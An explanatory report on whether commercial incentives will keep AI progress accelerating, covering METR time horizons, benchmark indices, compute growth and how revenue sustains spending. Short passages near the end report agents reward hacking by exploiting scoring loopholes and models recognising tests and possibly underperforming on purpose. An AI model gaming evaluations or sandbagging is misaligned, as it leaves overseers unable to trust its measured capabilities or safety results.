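# Will commercial incentives keep AI progress accelerating, and how much time do societies have to plan?

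## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to hold?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code and answering questions about medicine or law. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the best capability available. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. During training, a model learns from very large quantities of data, and the number of calculations this takes is called training compute. Compute is expensive because it needs specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity.

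Spending on such long-lived assets is capital expenditure, or capex. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. AI companies often report their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that took in $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if its revenue over the past twelve months was only $10 billion. Run rates therefore make fast-growing companies look larger than their annual accounts do.

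A common argument based on this spending is that market forces will keep AI improving at its present rate or faster, so societies have little time to prepare. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes this argument bluntly in *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He expects no shortage of ideas, chips or energy unless a war or a catastrophe intervenes, and concludes, "We're much more likely to run out of time to prepare." On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

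Many people reject this claim. In the same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that funders might pull back if profits failed to appear, which could stall progress for a while. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

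### The chain of premises

Taken apart, the argument needs six statements to be true:

1. AI is improving fast.
2. Money is a main cause of the improvement.
3. Commercial incentives will keep the money coming.
4. Nothing else will stop progress, whether a shortage of chips, power, data or ideas, or a decision to stop.
5. New capabilities matter to society soon after they appear.
6. Preparing for them takes longer than that.

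Statements 1 to 4 support the conclusion that progress continues. The conclusion that time is short also requires the two statements about society, because a technology can improve quickly for years with little effect on hospitals, banks and ministries. Those two statements have nothing to do with markets for chips or shares.

There is good evidence that money is a main cause of AI progress. Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) gives growing training resources as the main reason for progress. It cites "scaling laws", fairly simple formulas that relate a model's error rate to the resources used to train it. In the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. They also list better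 algorithms and more data as drivers, so the evidence supports calling money a main cause of progress but not the only one.

Money explains the "or faster" part of the claim less well. The best recent evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation by the Californian nonprofit, which measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI models helping with the research. The prediction that progress will accelerate therefore depends mostly on AI's usefulness as a research assistant,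 and only indirectly on investors, because someone has to pay for the chips those models run on.

Whether the incentives will last is a separate question. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, lists several motives for the race: a belief that the first company with a self-improving model will gain a permanent lead, distrust between the heads of the leading companies, and fear of China. Compute is also expensive, so the companies are under pressure to show revenue soon. Some of these motives could survive a few years of disappointing profits, but the companies might not keep up their spending. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply cut their investment if it fails to generate revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

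Incentives can also conflict with what executives say in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* presents METR's finding alongside Anthropic's plans for a very large stock-market listing and a 12 September essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. This is weak evidence that market pressure overrode him, because the speed-up METR measured began in October 2025 and most of it came before the essay.

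The record is mixed on how soon capabilities matter. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claim solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, while the Mint columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Bengio and colleagues report that software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Preparation is slow too. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that the European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act.

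The six statements are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be only 53 per cent. They are not independent, since fast progress attracts customers and customers attract investment. The conclusion could also hold even if one of the statements is false. CFG argues that existing systems could change labour markets and democratic institutions once enough people use them, with no further breakthroughs. If that is right, societies could be short of time even if a stock-market crash stopped AI from advancing beyond its present level.

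### Continuing, staying fast and accelerating

People who argue about AI progress often conflate the claims that it will continue, that it will stay fast, and that it will accelerate. Here, level means how capable the best systems are today, pace means how fast measured capability rises, and acceleration means an increase in that pace.

One common measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every four months, close to the current rate estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). With three doublings a year, the horizon is 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three.

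The doubling time is constant, although the curve bends upwards on an ordinary graph and looks like acceleration. The pace of anything that grows by doubling is better measured in doublings per year, which here is a steady three. Acceleration would mean a doubling time that gets shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a real case in which the doubling time was roughly 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

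The table shows how much acceleration matters for planning. It starts from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the same time, or 10 per cent less. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, *N* doublings take 4 × (1 − *r*^*N*) / (1 − *r*) months, or 4 × *N* when *r* is 1.

| What happens to the doubling time | Months to reach 128 hours (about three working weeks; 7 doublings) | Months to reach 4,096 hours (about two working years; 12 doublings) |
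|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer: progress continues but slows | 38 | 86 |
| Each doubling takes four months: progress stays fast | 28 | 48 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time: progress accelerates | 21 | 29 |

The time to plan could be short even if AI progress does not accelerate. At a constant exponential rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to three-week tasks in a little over two years, and acceleration would shorten that by only seven months.

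The shape of the curve matters much more for more distant events. The two-year task arrives in about two and a half years under acceleration and in about seven under a gradual slowdown. If doubling times kept shrinking by 10 per cent with each doubling, any number of doublings would fit inside 40 months, which is a good reason to doubt that a real quantity could follow such a curve for long. Forecasters strongly disagree about whether the time-horizon trend is faster than exponential, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name this disagreement as a source of vastly different predictions.

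The "present rate" also depends on which models one counts and over what period. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's figure for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change in the rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. If the recent, faster trend continues without further acceleration, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues reaches an AI that can replace human researchers by the end of 2027. Extending the older trend would give a later date, yet either projection could be described as "the present rate continues".

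Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treat all four as plausible. The OECD compares the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In the "continues" scenario, progress remains rapid, so it corresponds to "stays fast" in the table. AI systems in that scenario can, by 2030, complete many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. Even without acceleration, societies would have only four years to prepare for that.

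### A separate window for each event

The planning window is the time left to prepare a policy before the capability or effect it addresses arrives. It can't be measured until someone specifies that event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several things people may mean by an AI "timeline", including the time until a system with a particular capability exists, the time until AI changes something in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. These events might be weeks or years apart.

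The AI Futures Project defines three milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is a system that can automate all white-collar work. An official who writes security rules for AI laboratories should watch the first two milestones. A labour ministry has more reason to watch the third, and to ask how quickly employers would use such a system once it is trained, because workers lose jobs only when firms adopt the technology.

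Whether there is enough time to plan can depend on how quickly people adopt a capability. For example, a capability might arrive in one year while a law to govern it takes three years to pass. If the capability is medical diagnosis and hospitals need another four years to bring it into use, the law is ready two years early. If it is breaking into computer networks, attackers need no regulator's approval and may start within weeks, so the law comes about two years late. It is already too late to plan ahead for part of the cyber problem. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed intrusions that attackers carried out with the help of AI agents, some of them against operators of critical infrastructure.

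Even a carefully defined event can be hard to recognize when it happens. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met if capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of that research is a plausible reason. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Other outsiders are no better placed to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

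## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and is the pace still rising?

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the time horizons that METR publishes, so any flaw in that measure carries over into them. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task has a result that a program can check. METR then pays skilled people to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. (A geometric mean multiplies *n* times together and takes the *n*th root, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average does.)

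The next step is to try the tasks on an AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it take many steps by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six attempts at each task. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as:

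*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 0.8, or *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours.

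A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing each two-hour task.

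### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of those estimates and two later, second-hand figures. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long.

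| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
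| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in the calculations behind its January estimates. The later estimates have a more serious problem because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its enlarged collection had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent is longer than any in the collection, so its horizon has to be extrapolated. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

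METR responded with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 20 November, and its full title includes the caveat that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks, so the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is more believable than it would have been on the old tests, but it still isn't strictly comparable with the rows above it.

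### Why the doubling times differ

Quoted doubling times for the METR series range from seven months to less than three. Most of the difference comes from the choice of models and test tasks. METR's January post allows a direct comparison. The last column below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models counted | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original or enlarged collection | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
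| Since 2023 | Original collection | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged collection | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original collection | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged collection | 89 days | 17 times |

Measuring from a later start date gives a shorter doubling time on both collections, as expected if progress sped up around 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already raised this possibility, giving a long-run doubling time of seven months but adding that it may have fallen to four months in 2024. However, the shorter figures are based on few models. The enlarged collection has results for only 11 models that were the best of their time.

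Changing the tasks had almost as large an effect as changing the dates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 91 times as long on the enlarged set, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks. The 89-day figure for the speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on METR's choice of tasks.

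METR fits an exponential curve to the data, which means a constant doubling time. It found that, for models released up to March 2025, this curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date). It also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling. However, when METR joined its new estimates to the old ones for the earliest models, a constant doubling time fitted slightly less well than before, which is weak evidence that the trend has steepened.

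The newest figure is a doubling about every 3.6 months, which Faisal attributes to The Information's account of the November update. That is tenfold growth in a year, slower than the 89-day trend but much faster than the seven-month one. Because the tasks changed again, the new figure does not show that progress has slowed since January.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. Researchers also compare models using benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, but each benchmark is useful only for a short time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude 2 scored 35 per cent in July 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. Claude 3 Opus reached 47 per cent in February 2024, and Grok 4 reached 87 per cent in July 2025. Scores rose by 52 points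 in two years but can rise by at most 13 more, so progress on this benchmark will appear to slow however good the models become.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks into a single scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. It then chooses these numbers so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually obtained:

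expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Combining benchmarks makes it possible to place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on the same scale, even if no single benchmark separates them well. An easy benchmark separates weak models and a hard one separates strong models. Scores from models tested on both show how much harder one is than the other. Examiners use similar methods to compare students who took different exams.

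An ECI point has no natural meaning, but Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points went with a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon among the models METR has tested. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI estimates the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb, those speeds correspond to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, both close to the 3.6 months in the latest account of METR's results. Some agreement is expected because the rule came from METR's data, but the ECI gives no reason to think that METR's trend is badly wrong for this kind of task.

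Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for that test, so it could have missed a change.

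Epoch AI warns that its finding may not apply widely. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers use such tasks heavily in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks probably overstate how much AI has improved at work that is hard to check.

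The choice of scale can also create or hide acceleration. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) points out that most metrics rank models correctly without showing how much a gain is worth. Suppose a model's accuracy goes from 90 to 99 per cent in one year and from 99 to 99.9 per cent in the next. Progress measured by accuracy slowed from nine points to 0.9, even though the error rate fell tenfold each year. The paper compares two software engineers. One has to check the code every few hours and gains less and less from better models, because the success rate on such short tasks can't exceed 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and keeps gaining. Both descriptions of the pace are accurate, and which one matters depends on how people use the model.

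### Test results and real work

A 50 per cent success rate is low for most jobs. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard when they wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR says it doesn't publish a horizon for 99 per cent reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

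That reply addresses the speed of progress, but the tasks that models can do with high reliability are still very short. If *β* is 1 and the curve still holds at 99 per cent reliability, the 99 per cent horizon is one ninety-ninth of the 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

Companies have begun to publish AI's success rates on their own employees' work, which is a harder test than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per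 cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

Naam bases his criticism of the forecasts on time horizons calculated from such data. At an 80 per cent success rate, he estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published its data with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply.

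OpenAI's success rates doubled while its 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, and a rough calculation shows how both can be true. It places each range of task lengths at its geometric mean (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and draws a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points for each month. The 50 per cent horizon then grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks that they used to fail but remained unreliable at short ones. However, each curve rests on only two points, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside the range of the data, although the October one happens to match Naam's estimate.

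If this pattern is real, METR's expectation that all reliability levels improve together doesn't hold for everyday work. This matters for planning. A company can use an agent that succeeds half the time if the results are easy to check, as they often are with computer code. A hospital or tax office generally needs much higher reliability, and recent progress at that level looks slow.

METR has never claimed that its horizons describe whole jobs. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. Naam notes that the gap between the two may be as large as tenfold, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Real tasks are also messier, which probably explains part of the rest. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead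 of running an automatic test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software maintainers would reject half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

Work that depends on judgement shows an even larger gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned how well benchmarks predict real-world performance, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The tests measure models'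 current judgement, but measuring how quickly it is improving would require repeating the tests over several generations of models.

Other fields may still follow the same kind of trend from a lower starting point. METR's 2025 comparison, which included self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. But the data for many of the fields it compared were poorer than for software.

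Cheating adds further uncertainty. Agents sometimes exploit a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for it with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. At the top of the range, those decisions can change the estimate greatly. For a hypothetical model with a *β* of 1 whose horizon depends entirely on its results for 16-hour tasks, the horizon is about 11 hours if the reviewers accept 40 per cent of its runs as successes, and 37 hours if they accept 70 per cent.

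The models can also notice that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and has made safety testing less reliable. The problem appears to be getting worse in the latest models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reviews the safety documentation for two models OpenAI released in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, or even do badly on purpose, so its score may be too high or too low. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that deliberate underperformance explains GPT-6.2's slightly lower results on some biology tests, though he says this comes more from his general worry than from the scores themselves.

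OpenAI judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This suggests that models are getting better at AI research, but passing a threshold can't show whether progress has become faster.

### Pace and acceleration

The evidence for fast progress is strong where a computer can check the work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in 2026, Cotra extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend to the end of the year and got a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. She already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is about right, that model reached twice the length implied by the trend, and did so by September. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for expecting an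 eight-hour horizon by August, but the first estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours.

OpenAI's internal figures show that agents are also improving quickly at real research tasks, at least when measured at a 50 per cent success rate. For work that needs very high reliability or good judgement, there are too few data to estimate a doubling time, but the available data suggest slower progress.

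Acceleration is harder to establish. METR's series and Epoch AI's analysis both suggest that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024, but there is much less sign of a further speed-up in publicly available models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew from about five hours to about forty in a little over nine months, doubling roughly every three months. That is close to the 89-day doubling time METR had already measured in January. The ECI figures of 14 and 16.4 points a year come from different versions of the index and different periods, so the difference between them isn't evidence of acceleration either.

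Anthropic may be an exception. METR found that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This finding uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes models it has not released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the change. If the five-point rule applies to Anthropic's index, the company's doubling time fell from about four months to about two.

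METR is cautious about this result and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the gain in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals, which a company can do without moving the frontier any faster. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay finds that a large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data well. Progress would then still be accelerating, but by less than the headline figure.

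Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and even Cotra wants far more concrete evidence made public. Released models will provide a better test. If Anthropic's recent speed is real and the company releases its internal models, the best public ECI score should soon start rising clearly faster than 14 to 16 points a year.

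## How does spending turn into more capable AI?

A company that wants a more capable model usually buys more compute and tries to use it more efficiently. If customers then pay for the model, or investors expect them to, the company can afford more compute for the next one. Some parts of this cycle, called the investment loop, take only weeks, while others take years.

### From money to running chips

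Construction is the slowest part. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The chips then need installing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to start earning money from newly delivered hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

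Training a model takes several more months. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. If run lengths keep growing at the same rate, they will reach that limit around 2027, and developers will then need even more chips to keep training compute growing as fast.

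A company can start selling a model the day it is released. If a company breaks ground on a large data centre today, takes three months to install the chips once it is built, and then trains a model for nine months, customers can buy that model in about three years.

Renting a data centre is much quicker than building one. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But renting only moves computing power from one company to another. The world's total supply still grows only as fast as companies can make chips and build data centres.

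According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

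### Three sources of growth

Developers also find ways to get more out of the compute they have. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Its growth has three parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Each term is a yearly factor, so a value of 2 means doubling every year. The equation is true by definition. Fogelson and colleagues use the same three factors to compare rich developers with poor ones.

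Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, which implies that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A separate estimate from chip sales since 2023 is close, at 1.49. These gains come in spurts, though. Chips barely improved in value for money until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in value as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

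The fivefold figure is less certain for the newest models, because the leading companies have published little about their training since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Those totals cover serving customers as well as training, but they suggest that the growth has continued.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho and colleagues describe measuring it either by how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, or by how much more capable a later model is with the same compute. Estimates of the first kind vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold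 gains per year for the whole process. It also reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

With spending and chips growing as above, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year if efficiency triples annually and 49-fold if it grows tenfold. The rate of efficiency growth is the biggest unknown in the loop, and estimates of it differ widely.

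More effective compute produces more capable models. Bengio and colleagues conclude that larger training runs still help, although a growing share of the improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that amount at 15 ECI points (6.5 points for each increase by a factor of *e*, about 2.72).

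The ECI's observed rise of 14 points a year is slower than these estimates imply. If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 points, growth of 15 times a year should raise the ECI by about 17.5 points a year, and growth of 49 times should raise it by about 25. Efficiency may be growing more slowly than the high estimates suggest, or 15 points may be too high. That figure comes from comparing models that differ in compute, and the models with more compute are often newer and use better methods, so some of the gains attributed to compute may come from methods.

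### When does revenue keep up with spending?

Customers seem to want more AI than companies can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. But strong demand doesn't prove that AI has lasting value. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

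A simple model shows how strongly revenue has to respond to capability. Suppose that revenue varies as effective compute to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, ten times the effective compute brings ten times the revenue, and if *b* is 0.5 it brings about three times. Let spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow each year by factors of *s*, *h* and *a*. Effective compute then grows by *s* × *h* × *a*, and revenue by (*s* × *h* × *a*)^*b*. Revenue keeps up with spending when this is at least *s*. Taking logarithms gives the condition:

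*b* ≥ ln *s* / (ln *s* + ln *h* + ln *a*)

With illustrative values of 3.5, 1.4 and 3, the right-hand side is 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.34 + 1.10), or about 0.47, so each doubling of effective compute would have to raise revenue by about 38 per cent. The table keeps the first two values and changes the third, with a deliberately extreme case in the last row.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Smallest *b* at which revenue keeps up |
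|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7 times | 0.63 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 0.47 |
| 10 times | 49 times | 0.32 |
| 60 times | 294 times | 0.22 |

Faster efficiency gains make the condition easier to meet, because the company gets more capability without buying more chips. But it may not be able to charge for all of that capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that smaller, cheaper open models often match the expensive ones in less than a year.

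The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If a tenfold rise in effective compute also brings 15 points, the actual value of *b* is about 1, roughly twice what the illustration requires. Comparing revenue growth with growth in training costs checks this without relying on the uncertain link between compute and capability. At 14 ECI points a year, the relation implies that revenue grows about 8.6-fold a year, well above the 3.5-fold growth in training costs.

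The AI Futures Project doesn't expect this to last. It assumes current growth of five to seven times a year, which would still be enough. It also warns that the relation leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as a company using more of its compute to serve customers or earning a higher margin on it. The figure also covers only the leading developer. Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth among AI companies at around three times a year, though Anthropic is an exception. In the illustration, that implies a *b* of about 0.41, which is slightly too low. A successful leader could therefore pay for its own growth while the rest of the industry needed more and more outside funding.

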